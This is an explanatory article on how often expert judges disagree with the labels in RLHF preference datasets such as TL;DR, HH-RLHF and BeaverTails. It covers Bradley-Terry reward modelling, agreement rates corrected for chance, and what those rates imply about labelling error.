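# How often experts disagree with the labels in RLHF preference datasets

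## Preference labels and what counts as an error in one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers and says which answer is better. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train a model to produce answers like the ones people picked. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) call RLHF the predominant way of fitting language models to human preferences, and name GPT-6 and Claude 5 among the models that rely on it.

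Some preference labels are wrong. Several groups have tried to estimate how many, usually by asking people they trust more to judge the same answers again. Their results depend a good deal on what they count as an error.

### How a choice becomes a training signal

A preference pair records one choice as a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used such pairs to build InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers by labelers, who were paid to write and compare answers. It then sampled new answers from its models and had labelers rank four to nine at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so one labeler's misreading of a prompt can make many labels wrong.

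The reward model came next. It is a second language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of predicting the next word. In the last stage, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the main model from changing too much from its original version. At this stage, the reward model's scores replace labelers' judgments of individual answers.

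The link between choices and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, calls it the backbone of reward modelling:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that labelers will pick A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it.

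Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, a label for A gives a penalty of 0.31 and a gradient of 0.27 (one minus the predicted 0.73) that widens the gap between the scores. A label for B gives a penalty of 1.31 and a gradient of 0.73 that narrows it. So if A is the better response, a wrong label affects the scores nearly three times as strongly as a right one.

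### The datasets

Studies of label quality repeatedly use six public sources of preference pairs. The oldest is OpenAI's set of summary comparisons, known as TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") after Reddit users' name for a short summary of a post. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released its 64,832 pairs in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. In each pair, the prompt is a Reddit post and the answers are two short summaries of it. The researchers hired and trained the labelers and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

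Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, HH-RLHF, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They supervised the labelling much more lightly, using crowdworkers hired through open online platforms, mostly Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers chatted with a language model and picked one of two replies at each turn. On the helpfulness task they picked the more helpful and honest reply. On the "red-teaming" task they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so harmlessness training has to treat their pick as the rejected answer. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the worker reported only the weakest preference. They report about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming ones; Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak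 Supervision for Language Models*, put the public release at about 169,000 pairs. Anthropic spot-checked the workers' writing rather than screening them on the quality of their labels, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), described in March 2023, was built without hired labelers. Stanford researchers took 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and inferred the labels from votes and timing. If the later comment in a pair has the higher score, readers presumably liked it more, since the earlier one had longer to collect votes. The researchers acknowledge that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. Readers also see the current score before they vote, and a high score attracts more votes.

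A language model labeled the UltraFeedback dataset. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts, drew four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which produced 340,025 pairs. GPT-4 also gave each answer an overall score, but researchers at the company Argilla found these scores inconsistent. According to Hauptvogel and colleagues, the Argilla researchers rebuilt the preferences from the average of the separate ratings, so the same answers now circulate with two sets of labels.

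NVIDIA's HelpSteer series (papers from 2024 and 2025) is Lambert's best example of human preference data that a company released in full, along with how it was collected. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, unpaid members of the public compare two models' answers and may declare a tie. Its founders described the site in a 2024 paper. Two large public releases contain roughly 100,000 and 140,000 votes. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) combines them and keeps 155,577 pairs after removing ties and multi-turn conversations.

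HH-RLHF is old for the field, but researchers still train on it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, March 2026) uses it alongside the TL;DR data and UltraFeedback. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026) trains and tests reward models on its helpfulness half. *PLC-DPO* (August 2026) includes it in experiments with direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. These are all published studies, whereas large developers mostly keep their preference data private. An error rate for HH-RLHF is therefore direct evidence about a dataset that many papers use, but only indirect evidence about the data behind a commercial model.

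### Three standards for a wrong label

A label can be wrong by a checkable fact, by the written labelling instructions, or by the considered judgment of an expert.

The factual standard is the firmest but covers the fewest cases. A label fails it when the chosen answer makes a false claim and the rejected answer does not. But about 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's data asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and facts can't determine which of two stories about a frog is better. Even when facts are available, labelers may not have been expected to check them. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work. Those labels are wrong by the factual standard, although the workers did roughly what Anthropic expected.

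Under the instruction standard, a label is an error if the labeler didn't apply the rules correctly. This standard is weak because rules change. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler comparing a useful but risky answer with a careful but less useful one could choose differently on the two occasions and be correct both times. Rules can also be too loose to show that a label is wrong. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and SHP has no labeling instructions at all.

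Stiennon and colleagues print a real pair on which fact and instructions pull apart. A woman writes that she dreads shopping for wedding dresses, because her mother left when she was 14 and she may break down in front of her future mother-in-law. Summary A has her doubting whether to try on dresses at all, which she does not say, and also mentions her troubles with her bridal party. Summary B says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. That is accurate, and it leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. By the factual standard A should lose. The labelling instructions, however, gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to accuracy, with no fixed rule for trading one against the other, and on that reading A has a fair case. (The researchers picked this pair out of ten disputed ones to illustrate the problem, so it is no guide to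 how common such pairs are.)

Expert judgment can also serve as the standard for pairs where facts and rules don't settle which response is better. Stiennon and colleagues used their own judgment this way. They wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labelers because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. In other studies the expert is a graduate student or a subject specialist, and how much their verdict should count depends on how good the reason is for trusting them. An expert may also know less than the labeler about what the user wanted. The crowdworkers who labeled HH-RLHF wrote the prompts themselves, so a researcher who overrules one of their labels is in a sense overruling the user.

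An invented example shows how far the standards for judging a label can diverge. The prompt is "In one sentence, for a ten-year-old: why does the Moon change shape?" Answer A is a single friendly sentence saying that the Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon, a common mistake that confuses the Moon's phases with lunar eclipses. Answer B is two sentences about the phase angle and the illuminated fraction of the lunar disc, which are accurate but of no use to a child. The written instructions rank answers by whether they meet the user's stated requirements and use accuracy only to break ties, so the labeler chooses A.

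That label is wrong by the factual standard but right by the instructions, because A is one sentence in a child's language and B is neither. A primary school teacher would not give either answer to a pupil, since she would later have to correct A and would have to put B into simpler words. If she had to choose, she might pick A one day and B the next, and her colleagues might split as well. For her the label is neither right nor wrong. She has a clear opinion, which is that both answers are bad, but the form gives her no way to record it.

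A preference pair is ambiguous when competent judges have no shared reason to prefer either answer, which can happen when both answers are good. Pan and colleagues contrast two pairs. In the first, one reply moves a meeting to 10 AM as asked and the other moves it to 2 PM, so hardly anybody will hesitate. In the second, one reply gives practical help and the other gives comfort. They nonetheless assume that the second pair has a "true preference", in their example for the practical reply, and count a labeler who picks comfort as a source of noise. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but a study that makes it will report some differences of taste as errors.

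The rating scale partly determines how many ambiguous pairs enter a dataset. Lambert compares a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle to the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint and so forces labelers to choose a side. Dropping the weakest preferences, as Bai and colleagues did, presumably removes some toss-ups, and the rest enter training as ordinary labels. The reward model should give both responses in a true toss-up the same score, but a single label preferring A raises A's score relative to B's exactly as it would if A were excellent and B useless.

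### Why the direction of errors matters

A reward model learns to predict labelers' choices, and it can do that well even when the labelers are wrong. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that, for reward models trained only on helpfulness data, the score gap between two replies closely predicted how often crowdworkers picked the higher-scoring one. Yet Anthropic's researchers agreed with those crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

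How much harm label errors do depends on whether they consistently favour answers with a particular feature, such as length. Random errors, such as those caused by misclicks or tiredness, are unrelated to any feature of the answers. Researchers often simulate them by swapping the chosen and rejected answers. *PLC-DPO* does this in up to 30% of pairs, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) does it in 20% to 40%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) adds a version in which swaps are more likely when the two answers have similar scores. This is probably closer to how people make mistakes, but it still doesn't favour longer or more confident answers. These experiments add their swaps to whatever errors the released labels already contain. If 10% of the labels were already wrong, swapping 20%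 at random would leave 26% wrong.

A wrong label is a directional error when many other wrong labels favour the same feature. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two likely features: length, because longer answers look more helpful, and confidence, because a fluent wrong answer can beat a hesitant right one.

Suppose the longer answer is better in exactly half of 1,000 pairs, and 100 of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 50 favour the longer answer and 50 the shorter, so the longer answer is still chosen in about 500 pairs. If all 100 errors favour the longer answer, it is chosen in 600. The error rate is 10% in both cases, but in the second, length predicts the label. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that could use only length would fit this second dataset best by scoring longer answers about 0.4 higher, since σ(0.4) is roughly 0.6. Reinforcement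 learning would then reward the language model for writing longer answers.

A preference dataset can systematically favor one kind of answer even when none of its labels is wrong, and this shows only across many pairs. For example, if labelers pick the longer answer whenever two answers seem equally good, each choice is defensible, but the dataset as a whole favors longer answers.

Bai and colleagues found a reward model whose scores suggested a bias of this sort. In one test pair, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other answer is fluent and detailed but wrongly gives the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538). The reward model scored the false answer much higher, and the other pairs it got confidently wrong had the same form. The crowdworkers' labels may not be the cause.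 People wrote the false answer, whereas the training pairs contained only text from models, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the scores were off because the model hadn't been trained on human writing.

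## Researchers checking their hired labelers, and what agreement implies about error

Organisations that pay for preference labels often have their own researchers judge some of the same answers. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Peking University published agreement rates from such checks or from comparing labelers with each other. Most of the rates for choices between two answers are between 60% and 80%. Subtracting them from 100% gives the rate of disagreement, which can differ from the labelers' error rate because researchers make mistakes too and two people can agree by chance.

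### OpenAI's summarization projects

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) made the earliest of these checks, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on choices by labelers from the contractor Scale AI. In one task, "sentiment", labelers read a passage from a book and picked the happiest continuation. In another, they picked the best summary of a Reddit post. Each question offered four candidates, so two people choosing at random would match 25% of the time. For 5% of the questions, the researchers collected answers from five labelers, and after the project two of the researchers answered a sample of 100 such questions themselves.

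The researchers made the same choice as each other on 62% of the sentiment questions and 61% of the summaries. A researcher and a labeler matched on only 44% and 38%, and two labelers on 38% and 46%. The standard errors are about five points for the rates that involve a researcher and two points for the others. (The main text of the paper attaches the 38% and 46% to researchers and labelers instead, apparently by mistake, since the appendix table lists all three kinds of comparison.)

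The labelers also rewarded copied text. After training on 60,000 labels, the language model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts. They preferred a crude baseline, which repeats the first three sentences of a post, to the human summaries on 97%.

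Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model made only claims that the post supported, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But they didn't think accuracy could explain why copied text beat summaries written by people. They suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copying, which is quick and lets a person get through more work. Scale's quality checks missed this, partly because labels went straight into training, so a poor labeler's work could be used before anyone noticed.

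Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried to close this gap the next year. They collected labels in large batches instead of continuously. New labelers went through paid training, where for some pairs they were immediately told which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later fired the weakest performers.

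The agreement rates come from pairs in which both summaries were generated by the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, because researchers had labeled more of those than of any other kind. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of these pairs (standard error two points), and researchers agreed with each other on 73% (standard error four points). Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. The calculation excluded comparisons on which either judge was indifferent, which probably removed some near-ties and raised the rates.

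The 77% describes one kind of comparison. Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the best labelers on the easiest. The better figure for the TL;DR dataset as a whole is 73%. Stiennon and colleagues estimated it for the data that trained their reward models, weighting each labeler by how much work they did.

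They also took the majority choice of three labelers for the training pairs that enough people had judged, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They still collected only one label for most pairs, since three labels on one pair cost as much as single labels on three pairs. Reward models became less accurate when the researchers dropped low-confidence labels, and did not improve when they dropped the labelers who agreed least with researchers.

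Unlike in 2019, simple copying baselines did poorly with the new labelers on Reddit posts, although the two projects filtered the posts differently and so did not use quite the same human summaries. On news articles, labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary, and this time the researchers checked whether the labelers had made a mistake. In 20 of the 143 comparisons they examined, labelers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of those 20, the reference summary left out a key point of the article, often because its writer had assumed that readers could see the headline. In 10, it contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable and that the reference summaries were at fault. So at least some of the 2019 labelers' preference for copied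 news text may have been sound judgment, whereas their preference for copied Reddit text looks more like a shortcut.

### Checks on assistant data

For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI moved from summaries to the wide range of requests that its customers sent. The labelers who produced the training data, whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreeing with its researchers' rankings, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (standard error 1.5 points). A second group, which took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (1.3 points). Agreement within a group probably depends on things other than skill, such as how similar its members are, since skipping the test is unlikely to have made people better judges.

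Anthropic's HH-RLHF has the lowest published agreement between researchers and labelers on a choice between two answers. Bai and colleagues report 63% agreement on about 320 pairs from a test set that mixed helpfulness and red-teaming conversations. Sampling error alone is close to three points. They describe the result as poor compared with OpenAI's, and unlike OpenAI, they had not selected crowdworkers for agreement. But they suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices several points less accurately on it than on the full test set. If the sample contained unusually hard pairs, agreement across the whole dataset would be somewhat higher than 63%.

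Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though Anthropic had trained it to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Similarly, OpenAI's larger reward model matched researchers on 78.0% of the baseline pairs, while individual labelers matched them on 77.7%. A reward model learns from thousands of choices by many people, so one person's mistake has little influence on it. Anthropic's model had also gone through an earlier stage of preference training, before the crowdworkers' data, which may have helped. The results suggest that part of the disagreement at both companies came from individual labelers' inconsistency, which averages out, rather than from a difference of opinion between researchers and labelers as groups.

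In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers agreed more often on whether an answer was safe than on how to rank answers. About 70 crowdworkers at a Chinese annotation company judged answers that Alpaca-7B, a small language model, had given to provocative prompts. They first marked each answer as safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm. Then they ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. In the larger release, which has about 334,000 safety annotations and 362,000 comparisons of each kind, crowdworkers agreed with each other on 81.68% of safety labels, but only 62.39% of helpfulness preferences and 60.91% of harmlessness preferences.

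The 61% agreement figure includes pairs that required little judgment. The instructions required crowdworkers to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, and the answers came with their safety labels attached, so ranking a pair with one of each was more or less automatic. Agreement on the remaining pairs must therefore have been below 61%, unless the crowdworkers often ignored the rule.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), who used the same procedure in *Safe RLHF*, argue that ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately spares crowdworkers the confusion of weighing one against the other. It may do so, but crowdworkers who ranked the two separately still disagreed on nearly four in ten helpfulness comparisons, so the difficulty of trading helpfulness against safety can't be the reason for that disagreement.

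### Correcting for chance

An agreement rate of 62% is respectable when there are four options and weak when there are two. Statisticians handle this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The common measures have this form but estimate chance agreement differently. Cohen's kappa, for two judges, bases its estimate on how often each judge picks each category. Fleiss's kappa pools the judges' choices, so it also works for larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha pools them too, but corrects for small samples and can handle missing labels and graded scales. Gwet's AC1 assumes that judges guess only on hard cases, and its estimate of chance agreement is low when nearly everything falls into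 one category.

The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Suppose two judges mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe:

| | Judge 2: safe | Judge 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: safe | 84 | 8 | 92 |
| Judge 1: unsafe | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 88 of 100 answers. In Cohen's kappa, the chance that both say "safe" is 0.92 × 0.88, and the chance that both say "unsafe" is 0.08 × 0.12. These add up to about 0.82, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.34 with unrounded inputs. Fleiss's kappa pools the judges' answers, 90% of which were "safe", and comes to 0.33. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.34.

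For Gwet's AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, which gives a value of 0.85. The first three measures are low because the judges agree on only 4 of the 16 answers that at least one of them called unsafe. AC1 is high because they agree on nearly everything else. The low figures are a better guide to whether the judges can recognise unsafe answers.

Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem. The order of the two answers is normally arbitrary, so judges pick the first about half the time and chance agreement is 50%. All four measures then give practically the same number, which is twice the agreement rate minus one. For example, an agreement rate of 73% becomes about 0.46.

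Applying the correction to the developers' figures puts the four-way and two-way choices on a common scale. In the table below, the corrected value follows each agreement rate:

| Dataset | Chance | Two researchers | Researcher and labeler | Two labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2019 | 25% | 62% (0.49) | 44% (0.25) | 38% (0.17) |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 25% | 61% (0.48) | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) |
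| TL;DR baseline pairs, 2020 | 50% | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) | 69% (0.37) |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 50% | – | – | 73% (0.45) |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | 50% | – | 63% (0.26) | – |
| BeaverTails helpfulness, 2023 | 50% | – | – | 62% (0.25) |
| BeaverTails harmlessness, 2023 | 50% | – | – | 61% (0.22) |
| BeaverTails safety labels, 2023 | 51% | – | – | 82% (0.63) |

After correcting for chance, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about as much in 2019 as in 2020, although the raw rates were 61% and 73%. Labelers' chance-corrected agreement with the researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54 on Reddit summaries. The comparison is rough because the 2019 task was to pick the best of four and the 2020 task was to pick the better of two, but a difference that large probably does reflect the training and selection of labelers.

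Crowdworkers marked 55% of the answers in BeaverTails unsafe, so chance agreement on the safety labels is 51%. After correcting for chance, agreement is still higher on safety labels than on preferences. The same workers judged the same answers for both, which suggests that the low agreement on preferences has a lot to do with the question they were asked and isn't entirely due to carelessness.

### From agreement to an error rate

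Correcting for chance agreement doesn't show who was wrong when two judges disagree. To estimate that, we can assume that every pair has one right answer, and that one judge is right with probability p and the other with probability q. We also assume that their mistakes are independent, so one judge's error on a pair doesn't change the probability that the other erred too.

With only two options, the judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate C is therefore

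C = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which rearranges to

2C − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The left side is the corrected agreement from the previous table. Each factor on the right is one judge's accuracy on the same kind of scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Corrected agreement is the product of the two accuracies, so it is lower than either unless one of the judges is perfect.

On the baseline pairs of Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so 2C − 1 is 0.46. If they are equally accurate, (2p − 1)² = 0.46, which makes 2p − 1 about 0.68 and their accuracy, p, about 84%. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, so 0.54 = 0.68 × (2q − 1), and the labelers' accuracy, q, is about 90%. On this reasoning, the labelers' error rate is near 10%. Their 23% disagreement rate with researchers is higher because it also reflects the researchers' mistakes.

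The result is surprising because it makes the labelers better judges than the people who trained them. It also conflicts with how often the labelers agreed with each other. If labelers were right 90% of the time and erred independently, two of them would agree on about 82% of pairs. They agreed on 68.6% of these same baseline comparisons, which implies an accuracy of about 80% and an error rate of about 20%.

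No combination of accuracies fits all three agreement rates, even if some pairs are ambiguous or judges share biases. When two large groups judge the same pairs, agreement across the groups can't exceed the higher of the two rates within them, whatever the reasons for disagreement. Here it is 77%, while the rates within the groups are 73% and 69%. The likely explanations are sampling error (four points on the researchers' figure alone) or differences in which pairs and labelers went into each rate, so the 10% figure deserves little trust.

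The figures for the whole TL;DR training set are more consistent. Labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. If the researchers' accuracy is again 84%, both rates imply that labelers were wrong about 16% or 17% of the time. The 72.6% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers also implies a 16% error rate, if those labelers were all equally accurate. So if errors are independent, roughly one label in six was wrong in OpenAI's data from this period.

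The majority vote provides another test of the model of independent mistakes. By the same formula, labelers who match researchers on 72% of pairs should be right about 82% of the time. A majority of three such labelers would be right about 92% of the time and would match researchers on 78% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%, which is close to the model's prediction.

Estimating the crowdworkers' error rate in HH-RLHF requires an assumption about how accurate Anthropic's researchers were. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate is the full 37% disagreement rate. If the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, as OpenAI's did, they were right about 84% of the time, and the crowdworkers' error rate falls to about 31%. But the 73% comes from judging summaries, and chat replies may be harder or easier to judge. If we assume only that the researchers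 were at least as accurate as the crowdworkers, the crowdworkers' error rate is at least about 25%, which is the rate if both groups were equally accurate.

The formula also helps explain why crowdworkers agreed with each other on only about 62% of preferences in the finished BeaverTails dataset, even though the researchers checking their labels came to agree with them much more often. The Peking University researchers inspected at least 10% of each batch of labels, and their contract required 90% agreement to accept a batch. They rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, which they credit largely to splitting the work into a safety stage and a ranking stage.

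If crowdworkers err independently, 62% agreement on helpfulness means that each is right about 75% of the time, so even a perfect researcher would agree with them on only about 75% of pairs, well below 90%. For the safety labels, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 90%, in the middle of the reported range, so the batch checks may mostly reflect safety labels. Alternatively, the researchers may have seen the crowdworkers' rankings before deciding whether they agreed, and people easily accept a defensible ranking they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Either way, Ji and colleagues give no reason to think that 90% of the preferences are correct.

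### Ambiguous pairs and shared mistakes

All these error rates assume that every pair has a right answer. Suppose instead that researchers never make mistakes, but 54% of pairs are ambiguous and they choose at random on those. They would agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the ambiguous ones, which is 46% + 27% = 73%, the same rate as OpenAI's researchers. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether researchers are wrong on 16% of pairs or make no mistakes but often judge pairs that have no right answer.

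For HH-RLHF, the possible error rates range widely. All four sets of assumptions below produce 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, and all take mistakes to be independent:

| Assumptions | Wrong labels, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| No ambiguous pairs; researchers always right | 37% |
| No ambiguous pairs; researchers right 84% of the time | 31% |
| 40% of pairs ambiguous; researchers always right on the rest | 17% |
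| 74% of pairs ambiguous; nobody makes mistakes | 0% |

The third row is plausible, unlike the last. Anthropic removed the weakest preferences, which should have reduced the number of ambiguous pairs, but we can't tell from the agreement rate how many remained.

In OpenAI's data, a single labeler agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labelers did so 77% of the time. If labelers disagreed only because they were guessing at random on ambiguous pairs, the vote would have left agreement at 72%. The increase implies that labelers as a group leaned towards the researchers' choice on at least some of the pairs that divided them. It doesn't prove that the minority was mistaken, because a difference in taste can have the same effect. If five competent people in six prefer a warm summary to a crisp one, the sixth person's choice lowers agreement and gets outvoted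 just as an error would.

The second result is that researchers agreed on about 95% of comparisons after discussing them with each other. If they reached agreement because one pointed out a detail the other had missed, many of the original disagreements were mistakes. But they may also have settled on a shared convention for deciding close comparisons, or one may have given way to the other. Ziegler and colleagues had already found the task hard for people to do consistently, "including the authors!", because every candidate summary tended to have some flaw and a judge had to decide which flaw was worst. Two judges can disagree about that and still agree that the flaws they each found are real. Ziegler and colleagues thought it might be better to ask people to describe a problem or suggest a correction.

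Ambiguity makes an error rate estimated from agreement too high, but shared mistakes make it too low, because labelers who are wrong in the same way agree with each other. Suppose fluent but false answers fool every labeler on 20 of 100 pairs, and each labeler is independently right 90% of the time on the other 80. Two labelers will agree on all of the first 20 and about 66 of the rest, an agreement rate of 86%. The formula converts this to an accuracy of 92%, or an error rate of 8%, but each labeler is wrong on about 28 of the 100 pairs.

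A researcher who checked the facts and always chose correctly would agree with a labeler on 72 of these pairs and find the 28 errors. But a researcher who also read quickly, was fooled by the same 20 answers, and was right about everything else would agree on 92%, and the labels would again appear to contain 8% errors. This could easily happen with the HH-RLHF replies that contained dead links, since a researcher who doesn't click on them has no more reason to object than the crowdworker had. The true share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF could therefore be above 37%.

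Training labelers to match researchers makes the errors they share harder to detect. The labelers who worked for Stiennon and colleagues learned from the researchers' choices and kept their jobs partly by agreeing with them. This should improve their labels where the researchers have good judgment, but labelers may also pick up the researchers' blind spots, and agreement will rise if they do.

It is a warning sign when labelers agree with each other more than with researchers. On the 2019 Reddit summaries, two labelers made the same choice 46% of the time, while a labeler and a researcher did so 38% of the time. This fits the suspicion that many labelers used copied text as a shortcut for judging summaries. But the difference is only about one and a half standard errors, and on the sentiment task labelers agreed more with researchers than with each other.

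That check was also unlikely to catch the problem because Ziegler and colleagues drew their 100 questions only from texts by the original model, before any training on labels. The original model copied much less than the trained one, so labelers had fewer chances to show a preference for copied text. The preference became obvious only after the model had learned to copy more. Agreement measured at the start of a project may be a poor guide to agreement on the answers that labelers compare by the end.

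Even this comparison isn't possible with HH-RLHF. A pair normally has only one original label, from the crowdworker who held the conversation, so there is no rate of agreement among crowdworkers to compare with the 63%. Testing whether those crowdworkers shared a bias requires new labels for the same pairs, which several groups outside Anthropic later collected.

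## Outside re-annotation of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

Several research groups outside Anthropic published human checks of HH-RLHF in 2024 and early 2025. Only one reports how often its judges contradicted the original labels, and that group re-annotated just 160 pairs.

### Eight reward models and three lab members

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, began with a vote. They took eight reward models from near the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and had each one score both answers in every HH-RLHF pair. A model that gave the chosen answer the higher score counted as agreeing with the original label. The number of agreeing models sorts the pairs into four groups:

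| Models that agree with the label | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

The harmless pairs come from the red-teaming conversations. The top two rows add up to 25.8% of the dataset, so the researchers say that over a quarter of it shows low or no agreement with the models.

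The models can be wrong too, so that figure isn't an error rate. Yeh and colleagues chose outside models because a reward model trained on HH-RLHF might have learned the dataset's mistakes, but their appendix shows that several of the eight had HH-RLHF in their training data. Those models are more likely to repeat a wrong label, so the vote probably misses some errors.

The researchers then drew 40 pairs from each group, 20 helpful and 20 harmless. Three members of their lab who knew RLHF and this dataset well labeled all 160. They were experts in preference data, though not in the subjects users asked about, such as cooking or law. For each pair, they answered "chosen is better", "rejected is better", "both are good" or "both are bad", and wrote down their reasons. Like Anthropic, the researchers largely let the annotators decide what "better" meant.

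In every group, at least two of the three lab members gave the same answer on more than 90% of the pairs. The more models agreed with the original label, the more often the lab members answered "chosen is better" and the less often they answered "rejected is better", for both helpful and harmless pairs.

In a 2025 position paper, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh and colleagues report that the majority preferred the rejected answer in about 25% of the sample and called both answers bad in another 25%. Fleiss's kappa was 0.46 overall, and within the groups it ranged from fair (above 0.2) to moderate (above 0.4). It was higher for harmless pairs, perhaps because the lab members found it easy to agree that both answers were bad.

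### What had gone wrong

The researchers read the lab members' notes and assigned a cause to each problem pair. They did this for three kinds of problem, and the table gives the share of each cause within each kind:

| Cause | All eight models and the lab majority oppose the label | Both answers bad | Lab members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
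| Different criteria for "better" | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

One of the plain mistakes is in a conversation about what to do on a date. The user says that board games are a great idea and asks for other activities. The chosen answer is still about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. According to the note on this pair, the user might have wanted more board games, but the chosen answer didn't help with that either.

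The other causes of disagreement are less clearly anyone's fault. When a user asks for more things to do in San Diego, one answer suggests Legoland and the zoo and the other suggests shops and craft beer, and the better answer depends on the user. Another user wants a program that reads e-books aloud. One answer asks about budget and format, while the other names a program straight away, so judges who value precision will choose differently from those who value speed. Judges also have different thresholds, so when both answers are weak, a strict judge calls both bad while a lenient one picks the slightly better answer.

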